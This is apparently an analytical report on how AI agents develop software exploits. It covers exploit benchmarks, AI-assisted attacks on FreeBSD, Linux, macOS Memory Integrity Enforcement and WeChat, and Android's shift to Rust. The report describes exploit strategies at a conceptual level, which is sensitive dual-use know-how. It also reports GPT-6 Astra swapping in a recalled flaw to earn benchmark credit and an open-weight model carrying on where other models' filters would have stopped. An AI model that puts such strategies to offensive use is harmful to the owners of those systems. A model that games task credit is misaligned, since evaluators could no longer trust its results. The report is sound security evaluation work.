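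Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 tests itself, and only a Claude model checked whether the models had used the right flaw. In a comparison with human experts on 58 attempts, Claude made two mistakes, both in the attacker's favour. Such errors could have inflated Mythos Preview's score a little, but not enough to explain its lead.

### ExploitBench and the V8 sandbox

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, instead left the protections on throughout their benchmark, ExploitBench, and recorded how far each model got. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and Anthropic's results on it. The agent gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for one of 41 past flaws. A program then checks for 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the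 attacker chooses. It repeats the later checks with different random memory layouts, so an agent can't pass by copying an address it saw earlier.

Every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards could gain useful control over memory inside the V8 sandbox, and nearly all of these got no further. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard set-up, and only one did with its own proprietary tools, on two flaws. In the spring of 2026, then, the sandbox was a barrier to almost every model and stopped the best one on about half the flaws.

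The same sandbox looks much stronger in ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview succeeded with protections on in only 17 of 185 V8 tasks (9%), compared with 51% of the flaws in ExploitBench. The choice of flaws probably accounts for much of this difference. Lee and Brumley took ExploitBench's flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while many of ExploitGym's are crashes that Google's automated tools reported and that may have no serious use. ExploitBench also gave Mythos Preview the patch and six attempts at each flaw.

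ExploitBench also provides some evidence that agents can make exploits more reliable. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits relied on luck, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the developer of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complicated. If agents do the complicated work that makes an exploit reliable, a defence that works only when the attacker is unlucky will stop fewer attacks.

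### Many protections on a small program

ExploitGym used only two protections for each kind of target. Heelan tried many more in the experiments behind the forecast described earlier. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced over 40 exploits for QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Both models started from the same zero-day, which Heelan's AI agent had found, so they couldn't have learned an exploit for it from the internet. The six scenarios combined different protections with different goals, such as opening a command line or connecting to an attacker's server. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most scenarios took less than an hour, with a limit of about $30 of computing per attempt.

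In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a specified text to a file. Heelan had removed the interpreter's built-in functions for accessing files and the operating system. The protections included address randomisation, non-executable memory, a fine-grained form of control-flow integrity, a hardware shadow stack and a sandbox that stopped the interpreter from starting other programs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in just over three hours. The successful attempt cost about $50, or $150 including the other attempts running at the same time. At the expert rate of $5,000 a week assumed earlier, $150 buys a little over an hour of work.

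So many protections failed because a single flaw let the agents read and change the interpreter's memory at will, so they never needed a second one. The protections restricted what the agents could do with that access, but each had known gaps, and the agents could find a path through them by searching patiently. Even defences that could stop an attack elsewhere only slowed the agents down here. The V8 sandbox, by contrast, denies the attacker free use of the whole program's memory, and most models got stuck there. This suggests that one protection that forces the attacker to find another flaw is more useful than several that don't.

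The conclusion is based on one unusually powerful flaw in one small program. With a weaker flaw, address randomisation might have been a serious obstacle again.

### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic has run another test on several generations of its models. The agent attacks the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which runs by itself without the browser's process sandbox and several other defences. In the first comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives later results for 250 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, with filters that block most hacking tasks.

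These totals count attempts, not flaws. The agent receives crashes in 50 categories, works out which are useful and picks one to develop, so several attempts can end in exploits for the same flaw. A model that learns to recognise the best crash may succeed nearly every time. The jump from 2 to 181 shows that Mythos Preview could reliably do something Opus 4.6 could hardly do at all, but it doesn't mean that Firefox became 90 times easier to attack.

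Mythos 5.1 also achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 attempts (54%) on ExploitBench, which tests V8 with its own sandbox, randomisation and canaries on. Its success rate against Firefox's engine without the sandbox was 98%. The difference fits the view that the protections still matter for the strongest models. However, the two tests use different engines and flaws, so comparing them can't show how much the protections reduce success. Measuring that would require an experiment that changed only the protections.

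### How later models score

By September 2026, several models had surpassed Mythos Preview. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, includes scores on both benchmarks. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress toward an exploit.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
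| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

In May, Mythos Preview scored 17.5% on ExploitGym. Astra's score is more than double that, but the test had changed by then. The newer version has 869 tasks and keeps agents offline, and OpenAI let its models run without a time limit. These changes probably affect scores a great deal. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as exploit development, yet it scored more than 1.5 times as high. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security work, reached 39.5%. GPT-5.5 itself had scored 13% in the two-hour test. Special training may explain part of that threefold difference, but longer attempts may well explain some too.

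Neither company has published both the protections-on and protections-off ExploitGym results for these models, so their exploits' survival rates are unknown. Astra's score is equivalent to about 368 exploits. If OpenAI measured it with protections off, as in the original baseline, and if Astra's exploits survived at Mythos Preview's rate of 29%, about 105 would still work with protections on. The real figure could be much higher, because the survival rate rose with each stronger model in the May test.

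The ExploitBench score does provide some evidence about protected targets. Astra achieved code execution at least once in five attempts on each of the 41 tasks, compared with 21 tasks for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have benefited from knowing about old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different flaw from the following year and used that instead. ExploitBench gave it full credit, but ExploitGym's judge would have rejected the attempt.

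To reduce this problem, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training. Astra scored 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit the test's step limit less often. Astra's score probably fell from 100% partly because it could rely less on memory, but the new test is harder in other ways. It also covers official Chrome releases, and OpenAI cautions that some of the flaws may not allow code execution. The 39% is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with a newly public flaw.

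Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in its exploit chains. These are the kind of additional flaw an attacker needs to get past a hard barrier. Another OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, more directly measures the ability to find and use such flaws. Its 22 targets are the sort of software companies use to contain or filter untrusted material, such as programs that run other people's code or read unfamiliar files, and all but one of the flaws in them were previously unknown. Astra broke 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke 1. Astra did best against programs that run code, breaking 4 of 5, but broke only 5 of the 14 that read files.

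OpenAI treats these targets as a first layer, and its own systems put stronger containers around such programs. High scores on these targets don't mean that Astra can get through every layer. Irregular, a security company, tested the model independently, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### Stronger agents or weaker protections?

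Survival rose from 6% for GPT-5.4 to 18% for GPT-5.5. Both models attacked the same programs with the same settings, so the difference must come from the agents rather than the protections. GPT-5.5 may be better at getting past protections, or it may have built its first-round exploits from more powerful flaws, which would have made them easier to keep in the second round. Comparing the models only on targets that both had broken would help to separate these explanations. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 shared 91 such targets, but Wang and colleagues published the protected results only as totals.

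A protection can also lose value without any change to its code. Each time a researcher publishes a gap in it, later models may learn about that gap in training. If this is the main reason more exploits survive protections, defenders can regain some of that value by closing the published gaps, but repairs will help less if agents are mostly finding new gaps themselves. To test this, researchers could put an old V8 flaw into two versions of the engine, one with the 2024 sandbox and one with the current sandbox, and give both to the same agent. A much lower success rate on the current version would show that the repairs worked.

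Tests should also vary the budget, because a larger one should help an agent more against friction than against a hard barrier. Suppose an agent's survival rate is 10% with $50 of computing per task. If the rate rises to 70% with $5,000, the protection was mostly friction. If it stays near 10%, the agent has probably met a hard barrier, and its few successes may have come from finding another flaw. Researchers would need to record which successes used an additional flaw, since an agent that gets better at finding flaws could make a hard barrier look like friction.

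Such a test would also need several attempts per target in each condition, including with protections off, and a limit on how often the agent may crash the target. Older and newer models would have to run under the same rules. Much of what the test needs already exists. ExploitGym has a separate switch for each protection, and OpenAI's 20 recent flaws are less likely to be in the models' training data. Running Astra on those flaws again with the protections off would provide a baseline for its 39% result.

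## Demonstrations against fully protected systems

ExploitGym and ExploitBench leave out many defences that real products have, such as Chrome's outer sandbox and Apple's memory tagging. Several teams have instead used AI to attack complete systems. These are individual cases, so they can show that an attack is possible but not how often one succeeds. A success also means more in some cases than in others, because an attacker with an account on the machine has far more to work with than one who can only send it network traffic, and an agent guided by experts may get much further than one working alone.

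The table lists the best-documented cases. Carlini and colleagues reported the FreeBSD and Linux results in April 2026, and the security firm Calif announced the first macOS attack in May. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat that attack with a different model. "Full control" means root, the highest level of privilege on the machine.

| Target | Starting access | Human help | Time and cost | Result |
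|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file server | Internet, no account | None after the first request | Several hours, cost not published | Full control |
| Linux kernel, new flaws | Network only | None reported | Several thousand scans, cost not published | No working exploit |
| Linux kernel, one known flaw | Local account with an extra permission | None after the first request | Half a day, under $1,000 | Full control |
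| Linux kernel, two known flaws | Local account with an extra permission | None after the first request | Under a day, under $2,000 | Full control |
| macOS on an M5 Mac | Ordinary local account | Three experts | About five days, cost not published | Full control |
| macOS, mostly in a virtual machine | Local access and details of two flaws | Occasional hints | 43 active hours, cost not published | Access to kernel memory, no full control |

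### FreeBSD and the decades-old flaws

In the FreeBSD case, Mythos Preview worked alone after Anthropic's staff gave it a short request to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for the serious ones. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, it produced an exploit that let anyone on the internet take over a server running the flawed file-sharing service. Another company had shown that the older Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

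Carlini and colleagues say that all the exploits they discuss work on fully hardened systems with every defence enabled. For FreeBSD, this means every defence the system had, which did not include a canary in the flawed function or a randomised kernel address. The exploit is therefore little evidence of how well an agent copes with either protection. It still required an identifier with about four billion possible values, but the server revealed enough information to find it in a few guesses.

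The oldest flaws that Mythos Preview found would give an attacker less. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code let an attacker crash any machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. A crash is serious for a system that often runs firewalls and routers, but it doesn't give the attacker access to anything. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, though it was one of a thousand runs.

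The FFmpeg flaw is also hard to exploit. It began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Human reviewers and fuzzers missed it for 16 years. Mythos Preview found it and several other flaws in a few hundred runs that cost about $10,000.

A broader Anthropic test suggests that crashes rarely lead to control of a program. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest grades and a handful in the next two. It reached the top grade on ten targets, or about one run in 700, gaining full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced no crash above grade three. The models were looking for severe crashes, not trying to complete exploits, so even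 the ten top results may have needed more work before an attacker could use them.

### The Linux kernel

In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that it could trigger over a network, but it produced no working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to the kernel's layered defences. If each scan cost up to $20, as in the OpenBSD search, 3,000 scans would have cost up to $60,000.

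The contrast with FreeBSD suggests that the layers of protection matter. Linux randomises its kernel's location in memory, and a remote attacker has few ways to discover it or to learn why an attempt failed. But the FreeBSD flaw was also an unusually simple stack overflow, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the protections from the effect of the flaws.

A local account made the task much easier, and Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen chained exploits that gained full control. Cheng and colleagues later wrote that this ability to combine partial results into complete attacks had concerned Anthropic most. In one case, the model got past KASLR without an additional memory error, because the kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs an address that should have stayed secret. Attackers therefore have more ways around KASLR than a count of memory errors would suggest.

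Most of these exploits used flaws that were still unpatched or had only recently been fixed, so Anthropic described two built from older flaws. Its staff gave the model a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, using other flaws as well where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

That is a far better result than in ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview exploited 12 of 193 kernel flaws, and only three with protections on. The test conditions explain at least part of the gap. ExploitGym's agents had a time limit, couldn't choose which flaws to exploit, and got no credit for using others. Anthropic's two published exploits also required a network-administration permission that ordinary users don't have on most hardened machines, and ExploitGym blocks the usual way to get it by restricting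 user namespaces.

The half-day exploit needed only one flaw. An automated tester had recorded it as an improper read, but it also let an attacker change individual bits of memory. These changes were at a fixed distance from the attacker's own data, so the exploit didn't need absolute addresses, or a second flaw to get past KASLR. KASLR is a hard barrier only against flaws that require the attacker to supply an address.

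The other exploit began with a flaw that revealed one byte of memory at a time. A kernel protection limited which memory the exploit could read, and the model spent much of its effort working within those limits. This friction did not make a second flaw necessary. The model needed one because reading memory doesn't by itself raise anyone's privileges, and it overcame this hard barrier because a suitable flaw was available.

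At the $5,000 a week assumed earlier, $1,000 buys one day of an expert's work. Carlini and colleagues say that turning a known kernel flaw into an exploit has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. If the expert needed a week, the model was at least five times cheaper. Scale is probably more important than price, since a company can run 40 attempts at once but would struggle to hire 40 kernel experts.

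The model may have relied partly on memory. For a few other known flaws, it referred to published exploit walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues don't think this explains the two exploits they describe, because the model had written equally complex ones for new flaws.

### Browser chains that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's browser results are the most impressive and the hardest to assess. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser. In several, it gained the ability to read and write memory without human help. Staff then worked with the model to extend the results. One exploit could read data belonging to another website, such as the victim's bank. Another combined a browser flaw with a sandbox escape and an operating system flaw, so that an attacker could write to the kernel once the victim visited a web page.

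Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched. It published a hash of each document, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the document hasn't changed. A hash doesn't show what the document contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For flaws reported before the April post, that deadline had passed by 20 August. The post still gives only hashes for the two browser chains.

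Apple credited Anthropic's researchers with finding a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, that was fixed in macOS 26.5, according to Private DevOps. Nothing public connects that flaw to either chain. Other teams later used different AI agents to build complete Chrome chains and collected Google's rewards for them. This is better evidence for Anthropic's account, but it can't confirm how much of the original chains the model built alone.

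### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is probably the strongest protection in this group. Apple introduced it with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and according to its security guide, MIE is available on devices with A19 and M5 processors or later. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how MIE combines three defences.

Apple's allocators, the code that hands out memory to programs, keep different kinds of objects in separate areas. An attacker who exploits a use-after-free error usually wants to put one kind of object where the program expects another, and the separation makes this difficult. But the allocators can only separate whole pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes each on an iPhone, so they can't protect one small object from another of the same kind on the same page.

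Memory tagging catches overflows between neighbouring pieces of memory. The system also changes a piece's tag when it reuses the memory, so an old pointer's tag no longer matches. Apple requires the processor to check the tag immediately. Arm, which designed the underlying technology, also allowed a delayed check, but this would give an attacker a brief chance to act before the system noticed.

The third defence keeps the tags secret, because they offer little protection against an attacker who knows them and can avoid a mismatch. Processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next, and even a wrong guess can leave measurable traces that reveal a tag. Apple says it found and addressed three weaknesses of this kind during the design, and cites research showing that attackers can learn tags on Google's Pixel phones this way.

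Apple's attack team tested MIE's design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that real spyware had used, and a chart shows where MIE stopped six of them. It couldn't restore any of the chains, even by substituting new flaws. It also tried recent flaws that it thought were most likely to survive MIE. The few memory errors that still had an effect were too unreliable to build an exploit on. Calif adds that, according to Apple, MIE also disrupts Coruna and Darksword, two exploit kits that leaked more recently.

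Apple chose the flaws and judged the results, and it didn't publish enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It names one kind of error that the protections don't stop, an overflow within a single piece of memory. In the earlier example of the overlong name, the name and the value that records whether the user is an administrator could be in the same piece. They would then have the same tag, so the extra characters could change that value without causing a mismatch. Apple says such errors are extremely rare and seldom lead to a complete exploit.

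### Calif's exploit

Calif's team exploited a Mac protected by MIE about a week after finding the flaws it needed. Bruce Dang found them on 25 April 2026, Dion Blazakis joined on 27 April, and Josh Maine built the tools. The team had a working exploit by 1 May. It gave an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1 full control of an M5 machine with kernel MIE enabled.

Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to familiar types. The team relied on human expertise to bypass MIE, which was harder because the protection was so new. The team wanted to find out what experts could do with the best available model, so the result isn't evidence that the model could have bypassed MIE alone.

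After Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described them. Both were in code that Macs use to connect to file servers. One caused the kernel to treat one kind of data as another, and the other let a program read old contents of the kernel's memory. Neither is an overflow or a use-after-free error, the two errors that Apple's tags are mainly designed to catch, so the flaws got the attackers past the point where MIE stops most exploits.

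The exploit was also "data-only", meaning that it changed values the kernel relies on but never diverted the kernel to different code. This avoids pointer authentication, Apple's protection against such diversions. Tags protect many kinds of data, but Apple tags only smaller allocations and leaves some memory, such as global variables, untagged. The exploit presumably changed values that the tags did not protect. This is hard to confirm because Calif's list of Apple research still lacked, at the end of September, the full technical report it had promised to publish after its August talk.

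### A downloadable model tries the same flaws

Calif challenged others to build an exploit from the two flaws before it revealed its own method. Matt Suiche gave the task to an agent running Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The agent mostly attacked macOS 26.5.2 in a virtual machine on an M5 Max computer. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but reviewed its work, and sometimes told it that it had reached a dead end or should think harder.

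After 43 hours of active work over five days and an estimated 8.8 million tokens, the agent could change small values in kernel memory and read small pieces of it. It had also worked out the kernel's random position after nine restarts. This would have been enough to take over many older systems. But Apple keeps the records of each user's privileges in memory that ordinary kernel code can't change, and it cryptographically signs the most useful pointers. Both protections stopped the agent. It twice changed a setting that one of Apple's security checks depends on, and both times the system became unstable.

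A more mundane problem finally stopped the agent. To go further, it had to find the address of its own data again after each restart, but the virtual machine's memory rarely contained the necessary clues. The agent spent two days on this and kept trying systematic solutions, when the best option was to restart repeatedly until it got lucky. According to the published account, a busy physical Mac would provide more clues, and the remaining work is "real but boring". Because the agent wrote this account itself, its optimistic prediction about finishing deserves some caution.

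Calif's experts found the flaws and finished an exploit in about the time Kimi K3 spent on flaws that someone had already explained to it. This comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because the two attempts also used different models, macOS versions and machines. The account's list of active protections also omits memory tagging, so the trial may be better evidence about Apple's other defences than about memory tagging. A better test would give Mythos Preview the same two flaws on a physical M5 Mac, without expert help.

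The trial still suggests that the number of capable attackers could grow. According to the account, filters on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have stopped the project early, but Kimi K3 did not refuse. Anyone can download a model that gets this far, and someone with kernel expertise might be able to do the rest.

### Did five years of engineering fall in five days?

TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'* said of the Calif result that a product that took five years to build "was broken into in five days". Calif invited the comparison by mentioning Apple's five years of work and guessing that it had cost billions of dollars. Both time spans are roughly right, but comparing them exaggerates what happened.

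Apple designed MIE mainly to make iPhone spyware more expensive. Such spyware typically has to enter the phone from outside, escape from the app it entered through and then take over the kernel. Calif started with an account on a Mac and carried out only the last stage. Its exploit would help an attacker who was already running code on the machine, but wouldn't let anyone break in from the internet.

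The five days also exclude a lot of work. Calif had already been studying how AI could help build exploits that survive memory tagging, and it reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July. It says it found this particular route by accident. Still, the direct labour was cheap. Three experts working for a full week would cost $15,000 at the rate assumed earlier, or $60,000 at four times that rate, whereas Apple says full spyware chains cost millions of dollars.

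The time experts take to write an exploit once they have the right flaws is also a poor measure of MIE's value, because it leaves out the cost of finding those flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 kernel flaws lead to a working exploit without MIE and only two with it. If finding a flaw costs $500, an attacker spends an average of about $1,700 to find a usable one without MIE and $25,000 with it. MIE would make the search 15 times more expensive, even if the exploit took five days to write in either case.

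Nobody has published the real proportions. The title of Calif's talk at the Black Hat conference, linked in Suiche's post, refers to "the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities", which may mean the team discarded many flaws that MIE had made useless. If so, MIE was doing much of what Apple intended. But AI is making flaws easier to find, and Calif expects some will inevitably be powerful enough to get past MIE.

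How long MIE remains useful also depends on whether attackers can reuse their methods. Apple argues that fixing one flaw in a chain often forces attackers to start again, because MIE leaves them so few alternatives. If Apple is right, the fixes in macOS 26.6 destroyed most of the value of Calif's work. If the team can instead substitute two new flaws and keep the rest of the exploit, its next one may take less than five days. Blazakis and colleagues asked entrants to consider whether their techniques would be useful elsewhere, but no one has yet published a result that answers this question.

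### Attacks that memory protections may not cover

Two later attacks began from outside the device. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes an attack on WeChat, the messaging app used by almost everyone in China. A single call from someone on the victim's friend list took over the victim's account on an iPhone 17e or a Pixel 10a, even if the victim didn't answer. The compromised phone could then attack the next one. Calif says it used AI to find the memory error and write the first exploit in about two days, then took another week to build the self-spreading version. Calif's timeline shows the work taking a little longer than that, partly because WeChat suspended the team's accounts for several days.

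The exploit gave Calif control of the WeChat account but not the phone, which would have required further flaws. Apple lets developers turn on MIE's tagging for their own apps, but Calif doesn't say whether WeChat's maker, Tencent, had done so. If Tencent hadn't, this is another case like FreeBSD, in which a strong protection existed but did not cover the flawed code. Tencent had blocked the exploit for all users by 28 August.

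The other attack exploited a flaw in Screen Sharing, a macOS feature for which Apple released an emergency fix on 6 August. Esser's *Password Fiction* (2026) reports that Calif had a working exploit about four hours after starting to study the update. The Next Web's *An AI agent built a working exploit for this macOS flaw* credits the speed to an AI agent. On a Mac with Screen Sharing turned on, the exploit allowed anyone on the network to log in as any user without a password. The attack did not require corrupting memory, so memory protections such as MIE gave owners no extra time to install the fix.

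Carlini and colleagues found many flaws of this kind with Mythos Preview, including ways to skip the login on web applications and a critical error in how a cryptography library checked certificates. If memory errors become harder to exploit, attackers may use such flaws more, as they did after earlier mitigations. These flaws have been hard to find automatically because a program doesn't crash when it lets in the wrong person. Mythos Preview could often infer what the code was supposed to do and detect that it did something else.

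### Which attempts get published

Teams usually publish exploits that work and rarely describe the ones they abandon. Suppose 20 teams spend a month attacking MIE and two succeed. If only those two publish, readers won't know that the other 18 failed. Suiche's post, unusually, describes a failure at length, and calls its record of dead ends "the part of exploit work nobody posts". Even that attempt became public partly because it had got so far.

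The companies involved also have reasons to emphasise success. Anthropic sells its models, Calif sells security services, and Apple sells devices whose protections it tests itself. Anthropic did report several failures, including with the remote Linux flaws, which makes its account more credible. Carlini and colleagues say they could describe only their simplest exploits, because the more sophisticated ones used flaws that were still unpatched. Published cases may therefore overstate how often agents succeed and understate the best they can do.

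Calif's exploit still disproves any claim that MIE makes kernel exploits impossible, however many other teams failed. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better model or another week might have changed the result. The same is true of Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra couldn't defeat fully hardened targets.

Teams could make such reports more informative by adapting Anthropic's use of hashes. A team could write down its targets, budget and time limit before starting, publish a hash of that plan, and release the plan with the results once the flaws are fixed. Readers could then see how many attempts failed.

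## What moving to memory-safe languages has achieved

Most of the exploits described so far began with a memory error in C or C++ code. Mitigations leave the error in place, so an attacker can keep trying to exploit it, and with AI this takes much less effort. A memory-safe language usually keeps such errors out of the program before it ships. When it does, AI doesn't help the attacker, because there is no memory error to exploit.

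In the cost model, safer languages reduce the supply of flaws. They also help defenders win the race that Garfinkel and Dafoe described, because programmers introduce new flaws more slowly.

Proposals to move to memory-safe languages predate the AI models that now make the move urgent. Microsoft's security team wrote in *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) that tools and guidance for programmers were demonstrably failing to prevent memory errors. Evidence that a large, established product could change languages without a complete rewrite was still missing then, and most of it has since come from Android.

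### Android's record

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. It uses Rust for low-level parts of the system that programmers would otherwise write in C or C++. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's 2024 post on eliminating them at the source. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

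Memory flaws can shrink as a share of all flaws just because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. ThreatDown, a security company, reports that Google counted 223 memory flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. By September 2024, Google had recorded 27 for that year and projected 36 for the full year. The Hacker News (2025) later put the 2024 total at fewer than 50.

Together, the shares and counts imply that Android had about 293 vulnerabilities in total in 2019 and about 150 in 2024. Memory flaws fell by more than 80%, while other flaws rose from roughly 70 to 114. Since people were finding more of the other flaws, it is unlikely that memory flaws fell just because people had stopped looking. The number of memory flaws found still depends on the number of reports. Google received unusually many reports in 2023, when the number of memory flaws rose slightly even though their share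 kept falling.

Rust was only partly responsible for the improvement, because Google was also making its C and C++ code safer during these years. Google thinks this work may explain why the results were better than its simulation had predicted. It achieved these results without replacing its old code, and most of Android was still written in memory-unsafe languages in 2024.

Safer languages also seem to have saved Google money, which is unusual for a security measure. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25% less time in review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Developers may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it, so the language may not explain the whole difference.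 On this evidence, Rust may impose no ongoing burden, unlike a mitigation that slows every phone by 1%. In the first three quarters of 2025, Android's Rust code had slightly more net growth than its C++ code.

No other organisation appears to have published a comparable series, though several have begun similar work. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, in Rust and mathematically proving parts of the code correct. Chromium has replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Google is also using Rust in firmware, the software built into a device's components. Preventing bugs matters more in firmware than in an ordinary app because firmware has extensive control over the device but can't support many of the usual mitigations.

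### One near miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has about 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in roughly five million lines. The two estimates imply a 5,000-fold reduction, but Vander Stoep claims only that it is more than 1,000-fold.

The one flaw that the language didn't prevent was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads AVIF images. Code marked "unsafe" could write past the end of a buffer, and Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers probably couldn't have used it on most phones anyway, because Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that no program may touch. The overflow would have crashed the library without corrupting anything. Not every Android manufacturer uses Scudo, and Google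 is trying to make it mandatory. Scudo's protection against this flaw is a good reason to keep exploit mitigations alongside memory-safe languages.

An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If such flaws turn up at random, finding one in five million lines is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

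The difference in age between the two codebases could bias the comparison more. People have been finding flaws in Android's C and C++ code for many years, but much of its Rust code is recent and may contain flaws that nobody has found yet. Google's simulation assumes that a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average. At that rate, searchers would have found about 55% of the flaws in two-year-old code, and correcting for the rest would raise the Rust figure from 0.2 to about 0.36 per million lines. Rust flaws may take longer to find, because fewer people have experience looking for them. But even if searchers had found only one in a hundred, the density would be 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than in C and C++.

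Differences other than language may also contribute to the gap. Rust is new to Android, so its code has probably received more attention from reviewers, and the two languages may be used for different tasks. These factors could easily account for a twofold or fivefold difference, but probably not a 1,000-fold one.

The density of memory flaws affects how much an attacker must spend to find one. Suppose, with an invented price, that an AI agent can search a million lines of code for $10,000 and find every memory flaw in them. At Google's densities, each flaw costs $10 to find in C or C++ and $50,000 in Rust. If AI then becomes 20 times cheaper, those costs fall to 50 cents and $2,500. The ratio stays the same and the Rust flaw also becomes affordable, just as in the earlier example of the tedious mitigation. But five million lines of Rust contain only one such flaw at this density. Once somebody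 fixes it, the attacker can't find another in that code, however much they spend, until programmers add one.

The shortage of flaws affects exploit chains most, because they need several at once. Vander Stoep notes that when flaws are dense, attackers can combine them to get past even defences designed to stop memory exploits.

Comparing published vulnerability counts can make Rust look less safe than it is. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns that the Rust and C/C++ communities treat potential memory flaws differently, especially in libraries. Rust developers consider a library function faulty if ordinary safe code could use it to corrupt memory, even if no real program does. In C, the same misuse usually counts as the caller's mistake, and nobody reports a vulnerability in the library.

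### Why old flaws fade

Android's memory flaws fell while most of its code stayed in unsafe languages, which seems paradoxical. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code. Users, testers and researchers gradually find the flaws in any piece of code, and developers fix them. If each flaw has the same chance of discovery every year, however old it is, the number left declines exponentially:

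*share of flaws left after t years = e^(−t/λ)*

Here *λ* is the average lifetime of a flaw. With the 2.5 years that Google observed in Android and Chromium, half of the flaws are gone after about 21 months, and new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A large study of open-source projects, which Google also cites, found longer lifetimes that give a ratio of 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

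The table shows the formula's results for a program that has 1,000 undiscovered memory flaws and whose developers write all new code in a safe language. The last column shows the results if AI cut the flaws' average lifetime to six months, which is an invented figure.

| Years after the switch | 4.1-year average | 2.5-year average | 6-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
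| 1 | 784 | 670 | 135 |
| 2 | 614 | 449 | 18 |
| 5 | 295 | 135 | 0 |
| 10 | 87 | 18 | 0 |

Google advises against rewriting everything because the returns on a rewrite diminish as the code ages, and the same arithmetic shows why. If a team's C++ code gains 100 new flaws a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, the program settles at about 250 undiscovered flaws, only 34 of them in code more than five years old. Rewriting all of that old code would remove at most those 34. If the team leaves the old code alone and writes all new code in a memory-safe language, 216 of the 250 disappear within five years.

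Few teams can switch to memory-safe languages all at once. Google simulated a ten-year transition in a codebase that doubled in size every six years. Unsafe code kept growing during the transition, but memory-safety flaws still fell sharply by the end because safe code made up a rising share of new code.

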